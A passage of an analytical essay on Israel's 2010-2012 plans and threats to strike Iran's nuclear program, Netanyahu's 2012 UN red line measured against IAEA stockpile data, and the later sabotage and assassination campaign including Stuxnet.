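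By 2011 a new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said the army could carry out an attack, and Barak and Netanyahu put the plan to a group of eight ministers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). This time the trouble was the threat of a counterattack, since Iran had hundreds of missiles that could reach Israel and its ally Hezbollah had some 50,000 rockets in Lebanon. Barak says in CNN's translation of the recording that two ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, were "melting" as Gantz went through the difficulties and possible losses. Three officials told The New York Times that Gantz opposed the attack, even though he had certified that the army could carry it out.

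Yaalon's case is a good reason to be careful with public statements. In January 2012 he told Bergman that Israel was prepared to defend itself "in any way and anywhere that we see fit", and Bergman counted him among the three leaders behind a very aggressive stance. If Barak is right, Yaalon had recently balked at the real thing. (Yaalon declined to comment on what he called "distorted versions" of events. Steinitz would neither confirm nor deny.)

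According to Barak, Israel did not carry out its 2012 plan because of concerns about the United States. A large joint exercise was due that spring, and he didn't want to drag the Americans into an attack just as their troops arrived for it. He persuaded Panetta to postpone the exercise, but the new date was no better. JTA reports that the exercise took place in mid-October, about three weeks before the US presidential election.

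Netanyahu, who also wanted the strike, gives a different reason. "If I'd had a majority, I would have done it," he said in 2019, according to The Jerusalem Post. Barak's concern for the Americans fits badly with another story he tells. He says a confidant of Netanyahu sounded him out in the summer of 2012 about attacking two weeks before the US election, when Obama would find it hard to object. Barak called this a political trap. By September, according to several accounts that Sobelman cites, he had told Obama's confidant Rahm Emanuel privately, and without informing Netanyahu, that he no longer favored a strike.

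### How much did American pressure matter?

The United States had opposed an Israeli attack for years. President George W. Bush reportedly refused to approve one in 2008, though Barak says this made no difference because Israel had no feasible plan then. But the intense American effort to restrain Israel began in October 2011, so it can't explain what happened in 2010. That month, Panetta flew to Israel and asked for early warning of any attack, but didn't get it.

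Sobelman describes how the United States tried to hold Israel back. Senior American officials kept visiting, because they thought Israel wouldn't attack while the vice president was on his way. "You buy yourself three weeks at a time," recalled Daniel Shapiro, the US ambassador. Dempsey said publicly that he didn't want to be "complicit" in an Israeli attack. In July 2012 an Israeli newspaper quoted American sources saying that Israel's own security chiefs unanimously opposed a strike. Gary Samore, an Obama adviser, said that stopping the Israelis had in some ways become a more immediate objective than stopping Iran.

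The Americans also offered assurances. Obama said in March 2012 that he didn't bluff, and Panetta showed Barak what the new bomb could do. Barak believed the bomb would work but wondered whether Obama was bluffing. Netanyahu wanted a public American red line with consequences for crossing it, but Obama refused because he wanted to keep his freedom to decide.

Israel did get sanctions on Iran. In December 2011 the US Senate voted unanimously for measures against its central bank and oil trade, and a European oil embargo followed. Iran's crude exports fell by 60 percent. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Obama would have imposed the sanctions anyway, perhaps a year later. He also said American diplomats used the threat of an Israeli attack to win over Russia, China, India and the Europeans.

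Sobelman concludes that the United States, as the stronger ally, got its way without using its harshest threats. That seems right for 2012, but the Americans had an easier job than it appeared. If Barak's account is accurate, enough Israelis in key positions already opposed an attack, and American pressure strengthened their argument. The sanctions also helped, because it was difficult to claim that Israel had run out of alternatives when the oil embargo had barely started.

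### Was it a bluff?

Sobelman calls the campaign a war scare that Israel created to gain leverage over Washington. A good deal of evidence supports this. A senior Israeli military analyst reported that some of the alerts were meant to make the Americans and Europeans increase the pressure on Iran. In January 2012 Barak told Panetta that Israel was discussing an attack, but that same month he told Israeli army radio that a decision was "very far off". Israel also talked about its attack for a year, which a state that depends on surprise doesn't normally do.

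Israel's preparations suggest that Netanyahu may have meant to attack. In 2010 he and Barak ordered the army to a state of readiness called "P Plus", though the Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012) leaves open whether they meant to attack or only to send a signal. In 2011 Netanyahu ordered the army and Mossad to be ready to attack within 15 days. Tamir Pardo, who had succeeded Dagan at Mossad, doubted Netanyahu's intentions but said a prime minister couldn't give such an order only as a drill. Israeli drones flew from Azerbaijan to photograph Iran's nuclear sites. Netanyahu's national security adviser, Yaakov Amidror, believed the prime minister was serious.

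This evidence is not decisive, because a government would put the same aircraft on alert to prepare an attack as to alarm American satellite analysts. Pardo said that if the campaign was a deception, at most two people knew. The accounts of those two, Netanyahu and Barak, are weak evidence too. Netanyahu insisted in 2019 that the strike "was not a bluff", but he was two weeks from an election against Gantz, and a leader who may want to make threats again has reason not to admit to bluffing. Barak said more cautiously that the preparations were "all real, which doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it".

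By Barak's account, he and Netanyahu tried to win a majority of ministers over to an attack in 2011. This is better evidence of real intent than putting aircraft on alert, which they would also have needed to do for a bluff. It isn't conclusive, because the story comes mostly from Barak. He and Netanyahu also knew that some of the security chiefs spoke to their American counterparts daily, so they could have used a closed meeting to send Washington a message.

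Most likely, Netanyahu and Barak prepared an attack that they were willing to launch if the army, the ministers and America all supported it, and meanwhile used the preparations to get sanctions. Bergman thought so in January 2012, though he also predicted that Israel would strike that year. Ilan Goldenberg, a former Pentagon official, gave a slightly different account, in which Israel wanted the world to believe it would strike but hadn't made up its mind. A government that makes this kind of threat might carry it out, but is much less likely to do so than its preparations suggest.

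Burns said the prospect of an Israeli attack also made the Obama administration more interested in secret talks with Iran, which led to the 2015 deal that Netanyahu didn't want. Dagan and another senior Israeli intelligence official blamed Netanyahu for this. Ned Price, a spokesman for Obama's National Security Council, disagreed, saying that Obama had promised in 2007, before Netanyahu returned to office, to seek such an agreement. These accounts are compatible if the threat affected the timing of the talks but not Obama's aim of reaching an agreement.

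### After the window

Both Israeli dates passed in 2012. By Barak's reasoning, Iran should then have been immune, and an Israeli threat should no longer have been credible. Netanyahu kept making threats, but at the UN that September he used a different measure, the amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent, and gave a critical date in 2013.

Barak had also expected Khamenei to consider whether to build a bomb once he felt safe. In March 2025, American intelligence still saw no decision to build one. Barak could fairly answer that Khamenei was never safe, because America could still attack. But that would mean the closing of Israel's own window to attack didn't have the consequence Barak warned about.

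Israel's window for an attack also did not close permanently. Under the 2015 deal, Iran stopped enriching at Fordow and agreed to keep only a small stock of enriched uranium, which temporarily reversed two of Joshi's three developments. Israel improved its forces after 2021 and attacked in 2025. Barak's warning was most accurate about Fordow, where American rather than Israeli aircraft bombed the underground halls in June 2025.

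## Did Iran cross the line Netanyahu drew at the UN in 2012?

Iran never crossed Netanyahu's line, on the reading that best fits his speech. It made far more than one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20 percent, but it turned about half into solid oxide for reactor fuel, and what it kept as gas stayed just under 200 kilograms. Analysts mostly put the line at about 250 kilograms. However, Netanyahu gave no number and defined the line in two ways. Under one definition, Iran may already have crossed it when he spoke.

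### What did Netanyahu ask for?

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) compared a nuclear bomb's enriched uranium to gunpowder and its detonator to a fuse. He divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and said Iran had to make enough uranium at each stage for one bomb. He said Iran had finished the first stage, which put it "70% of the way there", and was well into the second. He expected it to finish the second by the spring or summer of 2013 and the third within a few months, or possibly a few weeks, after that. He drew his line just before the end of the second stage, at the 90 percent mark.

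Netanyahu never said "90 percent" aloud, and a commentator for the Washington Institute complained that his drawing left people unsure what the figure measured. It was the share of the separative work, not the enrichment level.

Netanyahu drew his line at enrichment because Israel could see and bomb the plants, while Iran could make a detonator in a workshop "the size of a classroom". He didn't trust intelligence agencies to find such a workshop, since they had missed an enrichment plant under a mountain for more than two years. His argument is serious and, like Barak's, doesn't depend on Iran having decided to build a bomb.

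Netanyahu also claimed that "red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war". He said that NATO's promise of collective defense had kept the peace in Europe, and that Iran had backed off earlier that year when America warned it not to close the Strait of Hormuz. These examples support his claim less than they seem to, because invading a country or closing a strait is a single, visible act that a government can choose not to commit. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was growing by about 15 kilograms a month, and no particular kilogram would look like a reason to start a war.

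American officials also objected that the other side learns from a red line that "they can go right up to it without any risk at all", as one of them told PBS NewsHour in *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012). By drawing his line near the end of the second stage, Netanyahu also conceded everything before it. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, complained in an article on the Belfer Center's website that Israel and America kept drawing lines, watching Iran cross them, and then declaring the next obstacle to be the real line.

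Netanyahu only implied that Israel would attack if Iran crossed the line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu* (2012), a Reuters report, notes that he never said so explicitly. BICOM (2012), a British pro-Israel research group, still thought he had "all but committed" himself to attacking in that case.

### Where does the figure of 250 kilograms come from?

Analysts converted the line on Netanyahu's drawing into an amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, put it at 250 kilograms and wrote that Netanyahu had insisted Israel would act at that point, though neither the number nor the promise is in the speech. BICOM put the amount at 225 kilograms. Reuters reported that some experts gave a range of 200 to 250 kilograms and others thought less might be enough. The Israeli journalist Ron Ben Yishai, quoted by Arms Control Wonk,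 said 260 kilograms.

These are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas, since the analysts compared them with the IAEA's figures for gas. About 185 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 percent contains one significant quantity. The higher estimates allow for the uranium-235 that the last round of enrichment leaves in the tails.

Iran could make one significant quantity of uranium at 90 percent from less than 250 kilograms of gas if it did more work on the last step of enrichment. By the formula for separative work, starting with 250 kilograms of gas, which holds 169 kilograms of uranium, takes about 240 separative work units and leaves tails that are still about 6 percent uranium-235. Starting with 200 kilograms means stripping the tails down to about 2 percent, which takes about 340 units, or roughly 40 percent more work. The 250-kilogram figure is a judgment about how fast a breakout would have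 to be, and a cautious Israeli planner could reasonably have chosen a lower one.

According to the Arms Control Wonk post, Iran probably already had enough 20 percent uranium for a realistic first weapon, which would make Netanyahu's line too late. Allison thought the line was too early. In an October 2012 article, also on the Belfer Center's website, he argued that no state would expel the inspectors and risk an attack for a single bomb. It would wait until it had material for about six bombs, so that it could test one and still have a deterrent, and he thought Iran was at least two years from that. He added that if Iran did expel the inspectors, Israel and America would have several months to respond.

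As the political scientists Hymans and Gratias point out, Netanyahu's position assumes that having enough highly enriched uranium is practically the same as having a bomb. Anyone who accepts this will find Allison's several months far too short to rely on, but the line will seem premature to those who think weaponization is slow and likely to go wrong.

### How much did Iran make, and how much did it keep?

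The table gives kilograms of gas enriched up to 20 percent, counted from the start of production.

| IAEA report | Produced in total | Sent for conversion to oxide | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189.4 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| November 2012 | 232.8 | 96.3 | 134.9 |
| February 2013 | 280 | about 111 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324.0 | 140.8 | 182.0 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 185.1 | 185.8 |
| November 2013 | roughly 410 | roughly 210 | about 196 |

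Most of the figures are the IAEA's own, from its reports of August 2012, November 2012, February 2013 and August 2013. The February figure for conversion comes from Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013). The May row subtracts the changes that the IAEA reported in August. For November 2013 the IAEA (2013) gave the amount left as gas and said that production was continuing at a similar rate, so the other two entries in that row are estimates. (Iran had also diluted 1.6 kilograms, which is why the last two columns don't quite add up to the total.)

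Total production passed 250 kilograms between the November 2012 and February 2013 reports. If production was steady, this happened in December, well before the spring of 2013. The amount Iran kept as gas never reached even 225 kilograms, though by November 2013 it was within about 4 kilograms of the bottom of the experts' range.

Netanyahu's forecast suggests that he was counting only the uranium Iran held as gas, not everything it had produced. Iran had 91.4 kilograms of the gas in August 2012. If it had added 15 kilograms a month and converted no more, the stock would have reached 200 kilograms in late March 2013 and 250 in early July, which almost exactly matches "next spring, at most by next summer". If he had been counting everything Iran had produced, he would have had to name December 2012. BICOM also counted only the gas, and explained within days of the speech that Iran could avoid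 crossing the line by turning its 20 percent uranium into fuel.

Others counted differently. Ben Yishai wrote that Iran had "already amassed about 200 kilograms", which is close to the total produced and more than twice the gas on hand. By his count, Iran crossed his 260-kilogram line around the new year. So in early 2013 an Israeli critic could say that Iran had crossed Netanyahu's line and Netanyahu could deny it, both in good faith. Netanyahu had not specified a quantity or form of uranium, so he did not face the choice PBS had predicted between carrying out his threat and having to "very publicly back down".

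### Could Iran turn the oxide back into gas?

At a fuel plant in Isfahan, Iran replaced the fluorine in uranium hexafluoride with oxygen to make U3O8, a solid. Centrifuges need a gas, so Iran couldn't enrich this oxide further. It made the oxide into fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, which produces medical isotopes.

By August 2013 Iran had fed gas containing 125 kilograms of uranium into the conversion process, and 87.3 kilograms had come out as oxide. Inspectors found another 10.8 kilograms in scrap, and the rest was still in the equipment or in waste. All of it was still enriched to about 20 percent, because conversion doesn't lower the enrichment level.

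Iran could have converted the oxide back to hexafluoride by reacting it with fluorine compounds, and it had already made 550 tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride from ore concentrate at Isfahan. It would have needed equipment suited to uranium enriched to 20 percent, which workers have to handle in small batches because too much in one place can start a chain reaction. The IAEA's August 2013 report does not estimate how long the conversion would have taken. That would have depended on the form of the material, with loose oxide the easiest to convert. Workers would have had to dissolve finished fuel plates first, and fuel that has been in a reactor is radioactive enough to need heavy shielding.

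Most of Iran's uranium oxide was in a form that was easy to convert back into gas for further enrichment. By August 2013 Iran had made 21 fuel assemblies of the type used in the Tehran reactor. A year earlier, the IAEA had listed such assemblies as containing 1 to 1.3 kilograms of uranium each, so the 21 held at most about 27 kilograms, less than a third of the uranium in the oxide. Only five Iranian-made assemblies were in the reactor core.

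Anyone worried about a breakout therefore had good reason not to dismiss the oxide completely. But Iran would have had to convert it back at plants the inspectors visited, and then enrich it further, before it could use it in a bomb. Converting the uranium to oxide thus gave Israel and America more of the warning that Netanyahu had said he lacked.

### Why did Iran stay below the line?

Netanyahu had predicted that Iran would back down if it faced a clear red line, and the figures for the summer of 2013 fit that well. Between the May and August reports, Iran made 48.5 kilograms of 20 percent gas and sent 44.3 kilograms for conversion, so its stock grew by less than 4 kilograms. The stock had grown by at least 15 kilograms in every earlier quarter since the speech, but it leveled off as it approached 200 kilograms. Iran also left 12 of the 16 cascades at Fordow idle. The other four were making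 about 10 kilograms of 20 percent gas a month, so running all 16 the same way could have taken the stock past 250 kilograms within a few months.

But Iran started converting the gas on 17 December 2011, nine months before the speech, and conversion had already held the stock flat in the summer of 2012. After the speech Iran went the other way for a while. It sent no more gas for conversion between the August and November reports, and the stock rose by almost half. That is odd behavior for a government that has just taken fright. (Some conversion may have continued, because the 2012 figures count gas in cylinders that workers had attached to the plant but not yet fed in.)

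Those who think the threat worked have a decent answer to both points. At 135 kilograms, Iran was still far from the line and had no need to hurry. Israel had also been threatening Iran since well before the speech, and Barak's warning of November 2011 came only a month before conversion began. Israeli threats in general may therefore still have mattered, but the speech explains less. It may have influenced where the stock leveled off, but it can't be why Iran began converting months earlier.

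Iran's explanation was that it needed fuel. This was partly true, since inspectors saw the fuel and confirmed that the reactor was using some of it. But Allison calculated in October 2012 that Iran had already made enough to run the reactor for at least six years, and in the previous year it had tripled the number of centrifuge lines making 20 percent uranium. Iranian officials said they would need more for four or five new research reactors, but in August 2013 Iran was still looking for sites for four of them and had given inspectors no designs. A need for fuel explains why Iran set up a conversion plant, but not why it converted three times as much uranium as it was putting into fuel.

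Iran may have kept producing 20 percent enriched uranium while converting the gas in order to preserve its position in negotiations. In 2012 the six powers had sought an interim deal that would end 20 percent enrichment, so continued production gave Iran something to trade, while conversion avoided a crisis that would have ended the talks. This fits the figures about as well as the explanation that the threat deterred Iran. The two are hard to separate because the crisis Iran would have been avoiding was an attack.

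Sanctions are the explanation that fits the stockpile figures worst. Netanyahu acknowledged in his speech that they had hurt Iran badly but said, correctly, that they had not stopped the nuclear program. Iran made between 43 and 49 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent in every quarter from August 2012 to August 2013, with no sign of slowing. A government that wants relief from sanctions has little reason to give up its best bargaining chip before anyone offers something for it. Sanctions explain much better why Iran agreed to a deal in November 2013.

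American military pressure is harder to rule out. Obama told the UN two days before Netanyahu spoke that the world could not contain a nuclear-armed Iran, but his line was a nuclear weapon, and Iran could have kept 300 kilograms of gas without crossing it. He and Netanyahu may have privately agreed on a stricter limit. In *The Case for Humility*, Makovsky (2012) reported signs that they were working toward a quiet understanding, and argued that what counts is whether Tehran finds a warning credible, however it receives it. The public record of 2012 and 2013 would look much the same whether or not Iran received a private warning that specified an amount.

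Iran most likely wanted to keep enriching without giving anyone a good excuse to bomb it. Converting enriched uranium into fuel let it do that without giving up any centrifuges or knowledge, and Iran had a plausible use for the fuel. Israel's threat probably made keeping the stockpile below about 200 kilograms more attractive, but it didn't get Iran to produce less.

### The interim deal and the centrifuges

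On 24 November 2013 Iran and the six powers agreed on an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, which took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent and committed to getting rid of its gas enriched to 20 percent within six months. In February the IAEA (2014) reported that 160.6 kilograms remained, and that Iran was diluting part of it and converting the rest to oxide. A year later the IAEA (2015) reported that Iran had diluted or converted all of it. Dilution was harder to reverse than conversion to oxide, because Iran would have to repeat the enrichment.

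Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake". Allison replied that Netanyahu should have welcomed it by his own measure, because it would reduce to zero the stock he had drawn his line on. Allison was right about the line, but Netanyahu had told the UN that it was meant to give sanctions and diplomacy time to make Iran dismantle its program "altogether", and the deal left Iran with its enrichment plants and its low-enriched uranium. Netanyahu's position was consistent, but it wasn't encouraging for Iran. BICOM had read the speech as an implied promise that Israel wouldn't attack if Iran reduced its stock. Israel kept to that, but demanded more as soon as Iran had agreed to give the stock up.

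Netanyahu also had a technical reason to be dissatisfied. His red line was easy to check, because inspectors published the size of the 20 percent stock every three months, but it was vague about what counted and covered only one route to weapons-grade uranium. While that stock stayed below the line, Iran increased the number of centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant and at Fordow from about 11,600 in August 2012 to about 19,100 a year later. The later total included 1,008 of a newer model, the IR-2m, which the Arms Control Association expected to raise capacity significantly. Iran didn't start up any of the additional cascades, though it could have done so.

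Over the same period Iran built up its low-enriched uranium, which the line didn't cover either. In November 2013 it had 7,154 kilograms of gas enriched up to 5 percent, enough for as many as six bombs after further enrichment if most of it was near 3.5 percent. With enough centrifuges, a state can enrich that material to weapons grade without holding a large stock at 20 percent, and doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line, and he blames a preference for tangible indicators over attention to a state's goals. The 20 percent stock was such an indicator, but Israel could infer little from it about how fast Iran could reach weapons grade if it decided to.

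Netanyahu's second definition of the line would have covered the centrifuges. He said the world had to stop Iran before it was "a few months away or a few weeks away" from having enough enriched uranium for a weapon. That is a limit on breakout time, however Iran shortens it. Iran may already have passed that limit. *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh 2012), written two weeks after the speech, cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. At the time, the IAEA's latest figure for Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent was 91 kilograms.

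## Did sabotage and assassination enforce the threats?

Sabotage and assassination destroyed centrifuges, killed experts and probably delayed Iran's work by some months, but they didn't enforce the red lines Israeli leaders drew in public. No known operation came with a claim that Iran had crossed one. The campaign was mainly a substitute for open attack, which suited both Israelis who opposed a strike and Americans who feared one.

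| Date | Target | Main suspect and evidence | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz (the Stuxnet malware) | United States and Israel; unnamed officials, details in the code | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced |
| January 2010 – January 2012 | Scientists and a manager at Natanz | Israel; Iranian accusations, an Israeli journalist's sources | Four dead, one wounded; no measured delay |
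| January 2018 | Nuclear archive in Tehran | Israel; its own announcement | No physical damage; new leads for inspectors |
| July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Israel; an unnamed intelligence official | Serious damage, by Iran's own account |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Israel; an unnamed Israeli official, hints by ministers | No measured delay |
| April 2021 | Power supply at Natanz | Israel; leaks to the press, hints by a former Mossad chief | Perhaps six weeks of output |
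| June 2021 | Centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Israel; Iranian accusations | About two months of work; inspectors' cameras lost |

### How much damage did Stuxnet do?

Stuxnet was malicious software that made centrifuges at Natanz fail while hiding the cause from the operators. It became public in the summer of 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged it. David Sanger of The New York Times based his account on 18 months of interviews with anonymous current and former American, European and Israeli officials, according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*. The Washington Post separately attributed Stuxnet to American and Israeli experts, in a report excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take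 Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found details in the code that matched Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, but couldn't confirm that Natanz used the particular equipment the code checked for.

Inspectors recorded the damage without knowing the cause. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, and it replaced about 1,000 machines. IR-1 centrifuges often break anyway, at up to 10 percent a year, which would be about 870 a year in a plant of this size. If Stuxnet was the cause, it broke slightly more centrifuges in a few months than would break in a year at that rate.

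Sanger's account gives a similar number of centrifuges but a later date. In the passage quoted by Tehran Bureau's *Obama Intensified Cyberwar against Iran Nuclear Program* (2012), the attack that temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 spinning centrifuges came a few weeks after Stuxnet's discovery, which puts it in the summer of 2010. The inspectors' figures fit the earlier date better, but they also show a brief shutdown in autumn 2010. No cascades were enriching on 16 November, and 28 were about a week later, according to Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*. Nobody outside Iran knew whether Stuxnet had caused the stoppage or Iran was cleaning its computers.

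The Obama administration estimated internally that the sabotage set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Losing a fifth of the running centrifuges for a whole year would have removed only about two and a half months of output, so the estimate must include something else, most likely the expansion that Iran would otherwise have carried out.

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose while centrifuges at Natanz were breaking, then held steady, though Iran had to feed in proportionally more gas. A February 2011 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted by Dawn, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) summarizes IAEA files that describe the arrival of hundreds of new centrifuges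 to replace the broken ones.

The institute's one good argument that the damage was worse than it looked was that Iran might not be able to keep replacing its IR-1 centrifuges. Iran Times reported that the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in all and had already used up enough for about 11,000. But by August 2013 Iran had about 18,000 installed at Natanz and Fordow, so either the estimate was too low or Iran found more material.

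Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further, calling the evidence of any impact circumstantial and the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) reports that she thought it might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran then fixed. Sanger argued in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges if its engineers hadn't been busy working out what was wrong. That is fair, but it makes the two-year figure a guess about what Iran would have done without Stuxnet. The measured damage amounts to a delay of months, and Iran made up the loss well before Netanyahu drew his red line in 2012.

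### Could hidden sabotage have pushed Iran to negotiate?

The attackers also wanted Iran to blame its own engineers, and Iran did fire some of them. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, use a mathematical model to ask whether this kind of self-doubt could make a government give up. In the model, a government under sanctions abandons a project if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is less than the cost of the sanctions. The government has to estimate that chance from how well the work is going, and hidden sabotage makes the work look worse than it is.

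Suppose the sanctions do harm equal to 30 percent of the value of success, and sabotage halves the apparent chance of success. A government that has never heard of such sabotage, and isn't suffering any, gives up if its chance of success is below 30 percent. If it is being sabotaged but thinks this only 10 percent likely, by the paper's formula it gives up if its true chance is below about 55 percent. If it thinks sabotage 90 percent likely, that threshold drops to about 32 percent, because it blames the enemy for most of its failures. An equally suspicious government that nobody is sabotaging gives up only below 16 percent. So an attacker whose methods are known has to keep attacking just to get roughly the result it would have had if such sabotage were impossible.

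Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet may have helped bring Iran to the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, though they admit that no one can know what would have happened without it. The timing weakens this idea. Iran had suspended enrichment once before Stuxnet existed, under an agreement with European governments. It signed the interim deal in November 2013, three years after learning about the malware, when it had more centrifuges than ever. Iran's doubts about its own engineers may have mattered in 2009 and 2010, but by 2013 sanctions mattered more.

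The model fits later events better. After a fire at Natanz in July 2020, Iranian officials immediately suspected Israel, and hardly anyone in Tehran still blamed faulty parts. Benny Gantz, by then Israel's defense minister, replied that "not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us".

### The killings and the archive

Attackers in Tehran killed the physicists Masoud Ali-Mohammadi and Majid Shahriari in 2010, the defense ministry expert Dariush Rezaeinejad in 2011, and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a commercial manager at Natanz, in January 2012. Iran hanged a man who had confessed on state television to killing Ali-Mohammadi for Mossad, but a confession from a prisoner facing execution is poor evidence. *Rise and Kill First*, by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, provides better evidence, reporting that Mossad selected fifteen key scientists and killed six of them.

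Any effect of the killings on Iran's enrichment output is hard to see. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist who survived a bomb on the day Shahriari died, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization within three months. In June 2011 he announced that Iran would triple its production of 20 percent uranium. The killings may still have frightened engineers into leaving or students into choosing another field, but inspectors don't count those losses.

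Fakhrizadeh had run the weapons work that Khamenei suspended in 2003. Gunfire killed him on a road outside Tehran in November 2020. A senior Israeli official told The New York Times that the world should thank Israel, which is close to an admission. If American intelligence was right that the weapons program had not resumed, his death could lengthen only a step that Iran had not restarted. It had no bearing on enrichment, which is where Israel had drawn most of its lines. (Israel killed many more nuclear scientists in June 2025, in an open attack.)

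Israel announced only one of its operations, the theft of Iran's nuclear archive. Mossad agents took the files from a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018, and Netanyahu displayed them that April, just over a week before Trump left the 2015 deal. Iran called them fakes. The files mostly concerned work before 2003, so they didn't show that Iran was building a bomb in 2018, and losing them did not slow Iran's nuclear program. But inspectors later found uranium particles at sites that Iran had never declared, including a warehouse that Netanyahu had named in public. The raid strengthened Israel's case that Iran was dishonest about its nuclear work, and Israel was still making that case in June 2025.

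### Natanz and Karaj, 2020 and 2021

A fire in July 2020 wrecked a hall where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran admitted that the damage could slow centrifuge production, then began building a replacement hall inside a nearby mountain.

In April 2021 a blackout hit Iran's main enrichment plant. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* quotes David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, as saying that suddenly losing both main and backup power would have destroyed some centrifuges, because operators need to slow them gradually. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production.

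By the IAEA's estimates, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by about 270 kilograms in the quarter that included the blackout, compared with about 525 in the quarter before. At the earlier pace, Iran would have added nearly all of those 270 kilograms before the blackout, so the plant may have lost most of the next six weeks' output. This rough comparison would overstate the loss, because Iran was also using some of its stock as feed for enrichment to higher levels. Within days of the blackout, Iran began enriching to 60 percent at the smaller pilot plant.

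Yossi Cohen, who had just stepped down as head of Mossad, came close to claiming the Natanz sabotage on Israeli television that June, when he said the underground hall no longer looked the way it used to. Later that month, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran first said it had foiled the attack, and later blamed Israel. Diplomats said the workshop was making parts again by late August. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four and didn't let the agency install new ones until December, so the IAEA couldn't say how many parts Iran had made in the meantime.

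### What did the time cost?

The campaign's defenders can point out that Iran never went to war over any of these operations. Israel accused Iran of retaliating by attacking Israeli diplomats in India, Georgia and Thailand in February 2012, and blamed Iran and Hezbollah for a bombing that killed five Israeli tourists in Bulgaria that July. Iran denied involvement. Even if Israel was right, these attacks were far smaller than the missile and rocket fire its ministers had feared in 2011.

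Sabotage also gave governments an alternative to an air attack when Israel was closest to launching one. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describes President Bush asking for a "third option" because he disliked both supporting an Israeli strike and relying on diplomacy alone. Obama told aides that if the cyber campaign failed, Israel might attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work. Meir Dagan, who ran Mossad's covert campaign, opposed an air attack. One of Barak's conditions for attacking was that Israel had run out of alternatives, so sabotage that seemed to be working weakened the case for a strike. A delay of a few months was much more useful in 2010, when an oil embargo was still to come, than it would have been in 2021, when Washington had few sanctions left to add.

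The case against the campaign is strongest for those later years. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and ordering the government to restrict inspections if sanctions stayed in place. After the April blackout, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif said that Iran could now fill Natanz with advanced centrifuges and that the attack would strengthen its position in negotiations. The sabotage moved work underground, reduced what inspectors could see of the program and made the Iranian hardliners' case easier to argue.

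The killing wasn't the only reason Iran returned to 20 percent enrichment. Members of parliament had drafted the law before it, and Iran had been abandoning the deal's limits since 2019 because the United States had left the deal. Iran would probably have gone back to 20 percent without any sabotage, though perhaps later. The harm to inspections is easier to attribute to the campaign, since the Karaj attack hit the cameras directly. By 2021, the damage to Israel's knowledge of the program probably outweighed the delay the campaign was gaining.

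### Can a deniable attack make a public threat credible?

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and coerce rivals, as Nixon did with the secret bombing of Cambodia. The covert action against Iran should have made it take the threat of an open attack a little more seriously. Stuxnet's makers knew things about Natanz that the IAEA didn't, and the archive raid showed that Israeli agents could work in Tehran. A government that will kill people on another country's streets has also shown that it accepts some risk.

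But a threat has to make clear what the target should avoid. Vićić and colleagues set out the usual conditions for coercion, which go back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. The target has to know that it is being harmed because of something it did, and that the harm will end if it stops. Stuxnet couldn't meet these conditions while it stayed hidden. Iran understood the killings well enough, but nobody told it which activity it had to stop to end them.

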